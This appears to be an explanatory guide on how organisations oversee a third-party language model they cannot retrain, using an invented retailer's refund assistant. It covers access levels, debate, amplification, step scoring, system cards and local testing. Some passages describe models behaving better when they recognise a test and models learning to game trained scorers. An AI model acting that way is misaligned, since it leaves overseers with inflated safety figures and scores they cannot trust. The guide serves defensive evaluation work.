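# Overseeing an AI model you did not train and cannot retrain: checks and monitoring in deployment

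## What the operator of a fixed model can see and change

Most organisations that use a large language model did not train it. They rent access to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or download a published one, and build their own product around it. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the model and answers for the results. The *provider* is the company that trained the model or serves it to the operator. The model is *fixed* in the sense that the operator cannot change what training put into it, although the provider may replace it with another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly separates the developer, the deployer or integrator, the end user and the fine-tuner, and notes that the company that trains a model is generally not the one that deploys it.

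The usual remedy for a model that behaves badly is to train it further, which only the provider can do. An operator who finds wrong answers has to work around them, and remains accountable to customers and, in some jurisdictions, to a regulator.

*Weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output. *Training* sets these numbers. Input and output are strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any string the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers typically train such a model by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the training text, which means making the tokens that actually came next as probable as possible. They then train it further to follow instructions. *Inference* is running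 the finished model, which doesn't change the weights. Software draws one token from the computed probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again for the next token. Because of this random drawing, called *sampling*, the same request sent twice can get two different answers.

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the next token is "approve" with probability 70% and "refuse" with probability 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "approve" to 84%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60%.

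The running example is an invented retailer whose AI assistant handles 1,000 refund requests a day. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's machines, and the retailer's software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface). For each request, the model receives the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, and writes a decision. The assistant may pay up to $200 per request, so it could pay out at most $200,000 a day.

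### Three levels of access

How much the retailer can observe depends on what the provider exposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (send queries and read outputs), grey-box (see some internals, such as log-probabilities) and white-box (full access, including the ability to fine-tune). These categories were written for outside evaluators who test new models for dangerous capabilities. For operators, the practical levels are text only, text with token probabilities, and downloaded weights that the operator runs without altering.

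An operator with text-only access sees the answer, any request the model makes to use a tool, and sometimes its written reasoning or a summary of it. The operator can also choose the input and repeat it. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this to measure how sensitive a model's output is to each token of the input, with no view of the internals. Any operator can run a crude version. Suppose the retailer sends one refund request 100 times and gets 92 approvals, then changes only the customer's name, sends it another 100 times, and gets 71. The gap is too large to put down to chance, so the retailer has learned that the name affects the decision, but not why.

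Charnock and colleagues list two obstacles for evaluators who can test only the commercial product. The provider's safeguards may hide what the model is capable of, and rate limits may leave too few samples for a firm result. The safeguards are hardly an obstacle for the retailer, whose customers will use the model with those same safeguards on, but rate limits and the price of each call do restrict how much the retailer can test.

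**Text with token probabilities.** The API returns the log probability of each token in the answer. One of OpenAI's APIs can also return up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. A single call can then show that, on a refund request, "approve" had a probability of 55% and the next most likely word 43%. An operator who sees only text would need many repeated calls to learn that the decision was close. It is easy to read too much into the 55%, which is the probability of the word given everything before it, not the probability that the refund is justified. If the model has written out some reasoning first, the final word may have a probability of 99% simply because the reasoning, good or bad, already led to it.

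This middle level has also become harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove both settings from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". Operators of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can therefore get log-probabilities only by turning off the model's reasoning. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow "none", so their operators cannot get log-probabilities at all. Providers have a reason to be cautious, because an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details such as a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

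An operator who runs downloaded weights on its own machines can read the model's full probability distribution, where an API might return only the top 20 tokens. It can also record activations, the intermediate numbers computed in each layer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) shows how activations can reveal hidden information. One of its test models was meant to keep the word "gold" secret. The researchers applied the logit lens, a technique that puts the state of a middle layer through the model's final output step, and looked at the 100 highest-ranked tokens. Many of them related directly to the secret, including translations of "gold" into several languages. The experiment suits the method unusually well because there is one word to find, which would not be true when investigating a wrongly refused refund. The paper gives the single-word secret as the reason lists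 of tokens helped more than abstract descriptions of features.

One advantage of self-hosting is that nobody else can replace the model. But an operator can have all the weights and still know nothing about the model's training data, the developer's own test results, or the details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues treat this kind of information as separate from access to the model.

### What the operator can change

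With the weights out of reach, nine things remain.

| What the operator can change | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The standing text that precedes every customer's message and sets out the refund rules |
| Supplied documents | Which order records and policy pages go to the model with the request |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the assistant can only look up orders or can also pay, and how much |
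| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar controls, where the API accepts them |
| Model version | Which model handles the requests, and when the retailer moves to a newer one |
| Thresholds | The refund sum or confidence score at which a request goes to staff |
| Human review | Who looks at which decisions, and whether before or after payment |
| Scope of use | Which products, countries and kinds of complaint the assistant handles at all |
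| Withdrawal | Switching the assistant off and sending every request to staff |

These controls differ a good deal in how firmly they constrain the model. OpenAI's API reference describes the developer's instructions as ones that the model "should follow, regardless of messages sent by the user". The model may still not follow them, because an instruction is just more input, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely but rules none out.

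Permissions work differently, because the retailer's own software makes the payments. The model only writes text that names a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with an order number and a sum. OpenAI warns in the same reference that this text may be malformed or contain parameters the developer never defined, and tells developers to validate it before acting on it. If the retailer's software rejects every payment above $200, that limit holds whatever the model writes.

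Developers are phasing out sampling settings, at least on newer models. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature to anything but its default, and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer has the setting, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Operators lose less by this than they might think, because even OpenAI's now-deprecated seed parameter, which is meant to make repeated requests return the same result, carries the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed". Operators can still adjust how much reasoning the model does. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 advises them to retest that setting on their own evaluations rather than carry it over from an earlier model.

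Operators can choose a fixed version of some models, but only until the provider retires it. OpenAI lets operators request some models by a dated name, which protects them from a silent switch to a newer version. It also retires those names. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months later. By contrast, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new model in August, October and November 2026. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their handling of images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. By OpenAI's account the change was an improvement, but a retailer that had tested an assistant for judging photographs of damaged goods before the fix would have been running a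 different assistant after it.

### Four terms for counting errors

Suppose that 50 of the retailer's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong. The *base rate*, how common a failure is before anyone applies a check, is then 5%. Now the retailer adds a check of some kind that flags suspicious decisions. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the check flags: at 80%, it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. *Specificity* is the share of good decisions that it lets pass: at 90%, it passes 855 of the 950 good ones and flags the other 95 for nothing. (One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.)

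Staff therefore receive 135 flagged decisions, of which 40, or about 30%, are wrong. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate of wrong decisions. If only 10 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, the same check would flag 8 of them along with 99 good ones, and fewer than one flag in thirteen would mark a wrong decision.

The retailer has to estimate its base rate. Say that staff examine 200 randomly picked decisions and find 10 wrong. That is 5%, but another 200 would have given a somewhat different number. To allow for this, staff can calculate a 95% *confidence interval*, a range produced by a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For 10 in 200, Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%, or 27 to 90 wrong decisions a day. To halve the interval's width, staff would have to examine roughly four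 times as many decisions. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which decisions were picked. If all 200 came from one quiet week in February, it can't be used to estimate the error rate in December.

### How operators work in practice

The best evidence on how organisations build such systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). It studies agents, which are systems in which a language model uses tools and takes several steps towards a task. The refund assistant is a small agent. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and ran a 47-question online survey that drew 306 valid responses. The main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot, and sometimes fewer, because respondents could skip any question.

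Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. Fourteen of the 20 (70%) used off-the-shelf models without tuning any weights. Teams attributed this less to lack of access than to the substantial work of tuning, which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. Two said the models already did what they needed. Upgrades caused problems even without tuning, because teams had developed their prompts and tests around one model's behavior. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason.

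Only 31 survey respondents answered the question about how they validated outputs. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and the question didn't measure how much they relied on each, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Among the interviewed teams, 15 of 20 had no formal benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions.

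The samples are small and far from random. Even if they were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85% around the 70% figure for the 20 teams, and from about 57% to 86% around the 74% figure. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, at large technology companies, and worked outwards. Most of the teams are in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers could talk only to teams whose company policy allowed it. They recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit and online course, an industry meetup and social networks. They offer the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of prevalence.

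The study is good evidence that capable teams choose to work with fixed models and have reasons for it, but only weak evidence of what share of all operators do so. It also describes practice in 2025. The interviewed teams named OpenAI's o3 as one of their models, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on December 11, 2026.

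## What training-time oversight and pre-release evaluation leave to the operator

A provider checks a model at two stages before operators can use it. During training, people or other models score the model's output, and the provider uses those scores to adjust the weights. Before release, the provider tests the finished model and publishes some of the results.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging a model's output during training when the task is too hard for the judge. Amplification, debate and process supervision are among the best-known proposals for solving it. Each produces a training signal, which the operator of a fixed model cannot use, but each also includes a procedure that the operator can run without changing the weights.

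### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert who cannot answer a hard question alone but can break it into easier ones. For example, to compare two designs for a public transit system, the expert might ask separate questions about usefulness, cost and risk. Copies of an AI model answer these subquestions, and the expert uses their answers to answer the original question. The expert and the copies form the *amplified* system, which should do at least slightly better than one copy alone.

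Training runs four processes at once. In the first, the expert answers sample questions in the way just described, while software records every subquestion and final answer. In the second, another model learns from these records to imitate the expert, whose time is scarce. In the third, this imitator takes the expert's place and works with copies of the main model to answer many more questions. In the fourth, the main model trains on these questions and answers, learning to produce in one step the answer that the imitator and the copies reached together. As the main model improves, so do its copies, which gives it better answers to learn from.

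In this scheme, training changes the model's weights to make the team's answer more probable, and nobody grades the model's own answers. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition into subquestions as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect the trained model to reach its answers by some other route. An operator would therefore receive a model that answers directly and leaves no subanswers to inspect.

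The experiments covered five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human expert. The algorithm had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. According to the paper, these results don't show whether people can usefully split up real-world tasks.

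### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose two agents are debating before a judge whether to refund a $180 coat. One argues for a refund because the customer returned the coat within 30 days. The other points out the coat was a final-sale item. The first replies that the policy exempts faulty goods from the final-sale rule, and that the customer's photograph shows a torn seam. The judge, who may never have read the whole policy, now only has to check whether the photograph shows a torn seam.

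The signal is a win or a loss, and training adjusts the weights to make winning more likely. The two agents can be copies of one model playing against itself. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues use an example about counting primes to show why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose an agent claims to know how many primes there are below 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million. It must also state how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes its count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent says which. They then halve the disputed range again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory terms, if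 the agents play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether human judges are good enough.

After training, the model can answer directly, and Irving and colleagues say there is no need to run the debate. An operator therefore gets a model that learned to give answers that can withstand an opponent's arguments, without the opponent or the judge.

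In their own experiment, however, the debaters were not trained and used a search algorithm to choose their moves. The judge was an image classifier that could recognise a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two players who saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won for 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and for 74.4% when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Debate therefore helped the judge without any change to its weights, though in a game where the players could see what the judge could not.

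### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. *Outcome supervision* would reward the faulty reasoning because it grades only the final answer, while *process supervision* grades each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

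A separate model, called a process reward model, learned from the labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A solution with five steps at 98% each scores about 90%, but if one step drops to 50%, the score falls to 46%.

People judge the steps first, and the scorer is then used in their place. Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among a model's solutions, not to change the model. A provider can also use the scores as a reward in training, which makes highly scored reasoning more likely. An operator of the resulting model may benefit from better reasoning, but doesn't automatically get the scorer and can't assume that the steps the model writes determined its answer.

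### What a system card can tell an operator

When a provider releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. A typical card reports benchmark scores, how often the model refused harmful requests, how well it resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round its safeguards), and how it performed on tests of dangerous capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. Some cards also describe test scenarios in which the model could deceive someone or exceed its permissions.

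These tests help the provider decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The retailer wants to know how often the assistant will get refunds wrong, and it cannot work this out from the card because a test result depends on the prompts, tools and users as well as on the weights. Ansari notes that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once software gives it tools and memory. Unnoticed technical limits can also affect results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that some of their test transcripts had silently overflowed the context window, the maximum length of text a model can take in. Correcting this removed a 1.8-point gap between the two methods they were comparing. The retailer could run into the same problem with a long returns policy and eleven emails from a customer.

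A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because the company in the scenario is obviously fictional or the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. If the model behaves better when it notices, the test makes it look safer than it is. Suppose the refund assistant gives in to 4% of customers who invent a sad story, but never when it recognises the conversation as a test. If it recognises three test conversations in four, the measured rate will be 1%. Running more conversations of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

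Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, so a tester can usefully compare how it behaved in test conversations it recognised with how it behaved in those it didn't. To find the ones it recognised, the tester can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Real past requests contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones do.

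When reading a system card, the retailer should look for answers to these questions:

- Which version of the model did the provider test, and is it the version that the retailer's software calls?
- Did the tests run with filters or other safeguards outside the model, and will the retailer have the same ones?
- What instructions, tools and level of reasoning effort did the model have?
- Which languages did the tests cover, and how long were the conversations?
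- How many cases does each figure rest on? Zero failures in 300 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of 1%, or ten failures a day at the retailer's volume.
- Does a score describe one attempt per question, or the best of several?
- Who or what graded the answers, and did anyone check the grading?
- Could the test questions have been in the training data? Lightman and colleagues could not rule this out for their main test, so they added exams published after the model's training data had been collected.
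- Did the provider look for signs that the model recognised the tests, and did the model behave differently when it did?

A card that leaves most of these open can still help the retailer reject a model, for instance if it reports poor resistance to manipulation, but it gives much less reason to approve one.

### Splitting questions and scoring steps with frozen weights

*Amplification* can refer to a person answering a question with a model's help, or to the training that teaches the model to imitate those answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the two separately. Only the training needs access to the weights, so the retailer can still split a refund decision into four questions: whether the return came in time, whether the policy excludes the item, whether the photograph shows a fault, and how much the customer paid. Staff can then check each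 answer separately.

Splitting can also lower accuracy. If the model gets each of the four parts right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 92% of the time. But ordinary code can look up the date and the price in the order record. If the model answers only the other two questions, the figure rises to 96%.

Step scoring at inference means generating several answers, scoring the steps of each, and keeping the answer with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models built from the base version of GPT-4. Their step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition maths problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions per question, step scoring got 72.9% right, outcome scoring 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The step scorer came first on all four groups of exams. The outcome scorer did worse than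 the majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics), and its overall lead over the vote came from the American Mathematics Competitions.

The retailer would struggle to copy this, because a hundred answers per request would mean 100,000 a day, and the retailer would also need a scorer that understands refunds. Researchers have found cheaper sources of step labels than people, but these too suit mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method that judges a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. The paper's own method takes labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and refund decisions have no equivalent.

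Step scorers don't transfer well even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites 2024 findings that existing scorers typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets, and did worse than general models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that agents are also difficult to score, because it is often unclear whether an action was correct until its consequences are known. It also warns that models can learn to game a trained scorer, and favours checks written as code. For operators working outside mathematics, the more realistic form of process supervision seems to be using code to check the steps it can and prompting a general model to criticise the rest.

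### Having models argue before a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate that needs no training. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only the proposer defending its answer. The tasks are programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the correct verdict is known.

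The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of separate scores for identifying correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so the operator can leave out the rebuttals.

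In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an operator can test for both conditions in advance. The retailer would have the critic and the judge separately classify past decisions whose correct outcomes it knows, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A random sample would contain few wrong decisions, so the retailer should add known mistakes from its complaints file.

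The judge can also be a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement from debate is real, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing because the study arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic.

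An earlier experiment, on claims about COVID-19, found a smaller gain from a higher starting accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard only one side. These results suggest that if the retailer shows its staff a model's argument for refusing a refund, it should also show them the best argument for paying it.

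### Debate against a majority vote

Much of the recent literature uses *multi-agent debate* to mean a procedure with no separate judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. This takes many calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over an equal number of independent answers, a method known as *self-consistency*.

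Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five agents with a vote on the agents' opening answers, using seven benchmarks per model. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also needed less computation, since it stopped before the debate began.

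They also offer an explanation. Suppose an agent has six units of belief in the right answer and four in a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads a peer's answer and adds one unit to whichever answer the peer gave. If the peer is also right 60% of the time, the agent's belief in the right answer moves to 7/11 with probability 60% and to 6/11 with probability 40%. Weighted by those probabilities, the average is still exactly 60%, so reading the peer's answer doesn't make the agent more accurate on average. Mathematicians call a process like this a *martingale*.

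The argument assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Debate would help if right answers were more persuasive, and Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct responses more influence. But wrong answers can also be more persuasive. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. With diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

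Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of debate and voting at equal numbers of calls, testing 23 open-weight models. Three agents debating over three rounds averaged 84.4% on four automatically scored tasks, while a vote among nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents had to reread each other's answers. Teams of different models scored one point below a vote among the same models. The tests used small models because these still make enough mistakes on standard benchmarks for an improvement to show, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models.

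Debate does sometimes beat a majority vote. *MADIAVE* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing does not state outright, a task similar to the retailer's. With ten calls each, debate reached 87.9% and a majority vote 86.7%. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that debate beat a nine-answer vote on three models when agents were given a memory of earlier cases and an estimate of confidence. Both gains required a specially designed procedure, and debate can cost more for the same number of calls because debaters have more to read. The retailer should therefore try a vote first and use debate only if it does better on the retailer's own refund cases.

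Neither method helps much when the model is usually wrong about a particular kind of case. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of nine answers will then be wrong only 10% of the time. But if the model misreads one clause of the returns policy and gets such cases wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 90% of the time. On economics questions where most agents started with the wrong answer, all three debate methods compared in *Remember and Reweight* ended below 10% accuracy.

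### Whether good training makes later checks redundant

A provider has far more data, computing power and expertise than the retailer. If it has trained the model well, the retailer's checks could be a waste of money, and some could do harm. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judge for Carro and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 85.3% before it read the debates to 79.0% afterwards. The drop could be chance (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in the same role, but an operator can't assume that an extra check is harmless.

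Training changes how a model behaves on average but does not certify any single answer. A model that decides 99.9% of refunds correctly still makes about one mistake a day at the retailer's volume, and the retailer can't tell from the model's training which decision was wrong. Proponents of debate do not claim otherwise. Irving and colleagues write that "debate is not designed as a solution to robustness issues", meaning failures in conditions unlike those of training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what it would take to argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument depends on training continuing during deployment, which the operator of a fixed model can't arrange, and on a setting that tolerates some errors.

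The objection is right about cost, though. At 50 mistakes a day, the check from the previous section produces 135 flags and catches 40 mistakes. With refunds capped at $200, it prevents at most $8,000 of wrongful payments, or about $59 per flag. At one mistake a day, it still produces about 101 flags but prevents at most $160 on average, or about $1.60 per flag, less than it costs to have someone read the case. The retailer would do better to drop the check or replace it with a more specific one, unless a wrong decision can cost it much more than the refund.

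## Testing the model on the operator's own tasks

To learn how often the assistant will get refunds wrong, the retailer has to test it with the retailer's own refund cases, policy, instructions and tools. Many companies do this haphazardly. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their product, 19 relied on developers to test as a side task, and 7 had no explicit criteria for a good result. The sample is small, so even if it were random, the 17 companies (63%) with little confidence in updates would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 44% to 78% among similar firms.

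A usable test has eight steps. The retailer lists the failures that matter and how serious each is, then sets an acceptable rate for each. Next, it samples real cases and has two people label them. It then runs each case several times, varies the wording and the tools, computes intervals, and decides.

### Why a benchmark score can't replace a local test

The closest public benchmark to the retailer's task is probably τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has to follow written rules on refunds and cancellations. Both the rules and the software that connects the model to its tools differ from the retailer's.

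Lu and colleagues measured how much a model's performance depends on the software it runs in. They built 94 tasks from the work of seven companies and ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different commercial agent products. It scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

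*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for which questions happened to be chosen (*New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance). Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. The retailer needs generalized accuracy for its own future refund requests, and no public benchmark is a sample of those.

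Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so in July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its questions from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and domain experts can contribute datasets and receive a comparison of leading models in return. The comparison could help an operator choose a model, but the operator would still have to test the product it builds around that model.

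### Listing failures and setting limits

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable ways of reaching an acceptable result. For example, an airline's AI agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. This does no harm if the caller owns the account, but anyone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

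They count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks grounds for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The retailer should count such handovers the same way but limit how often they happen, since an assistant could otherwise avoid every mistake by passing every request to a person.

Suppose the retailer decides to test for three failures: paying a claim that the policy excludes, refusing a valid claim, and paying somebody who isn't the account holder. At 1,000 requests a day, each percentage point of wrongly paid claims costs at most $2,000 a day. The retailer accepts a 3% rate of wrongly paid claims, which is roughly its own staff's error rate, and a 4% rate of wrongful refusals, which customers can appeal. It limits payments to impostors to 0.1% of attempts. It should set these limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the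 assistant already meets.

The right limits depend on what happens after the model answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person approves its work, but inadequate if it acts alone.

Separate limits for minor and grave violations are safer than one combined score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the violations' average severity, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits grave violations in 1%.

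A short list of failures also makes the test easier to build. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked AI coding assistants to write tests for 20 agents. Without guidance, the assistants produced an average of more than 12 measures per agent and favoured measures such as response time over whether the agent had done its job. Only 30% of the tests ran successfully. Some assistants planned to judge the meaning of an answer but then wrote code that counted keywords. With a tool that supplied guidance on evaluation, 65% of tests ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. An operator who delegates this work still has to read the code to check that it measures what was planned.

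### Sampling and labelling cases

The retailer draws 500 requests at random from the past twelve months, so the sample includes both the December rush and quiet weeks. If one request in 200 comes from an impostor, the 500 will contain only two or three. The retailer therefore collects 300 more impostor cases from its fraud records and reports their results separately, because including them would distort the overall error rate. It sets aside another 200 ordinary requests for developing the assistant's instructions. If staff instead adjusted the instructions until the assistant did well on the 500, the score would no longer predict how it handles new requests.

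A single email is easy to replay, but a conversation is harder because the customer's second message was a reply to what a member of staff had written. τ-bench avoids this problem by having another model play the customer. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The retailer can do the same with a copy of its order database, so no money moves during the test.

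Two people who know the policy then decide each case independently, without seeing the assistant's decision. Suppose they agree on 470 of the 500 cases, or 94%. If each approves 80% of claims, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. A manager settles the 30 cases they disagree on. If many of those involve the same clause, the policy is probably unclear, and the retailer should rewrite it before concluding that a model applies it inconsistently.

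Wrong labels matter most when the model makes few errors. If the assistant is wrong in 4% of cases and 2% of the labels are also wrong, the measured error rate will be about 5.8%. Published benchmarks can have many more errors than this. An earlier review found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was markedly higher on those tasks, and the models also looked less overconfident, since confident, correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is faulty.

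### Running each case several times

The same request can get different answers even at a temperature of zero. The provider's servers process requests in changing batches, which causes small rounding differences that can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect with *outcome consistency*. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks.

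A task's consistency score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula divides the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Using only a few runs makes a model look more consistent than it is. A task that succeeds half the time would score 0 over unlimited runs, but it averages 0.2 over five.

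Suppose the retailer runs each of its 500 cases five times. The assistant gets 465 right every time, 10 wrong every time, and 25 wrong in two runs out of five. Its outcome consistency is 0.95 and its error rate is 4%, or 100 wrong decisions in 2,500. A single run of the 500 cases would show about 20 errors. Ten would be the cases the assistant always gets wrong, which may well share a cause that staff can find, such as a misread clause. The rest would come by chance from the 25 unstable cases, and the other 15 or so unstable cases would pass.

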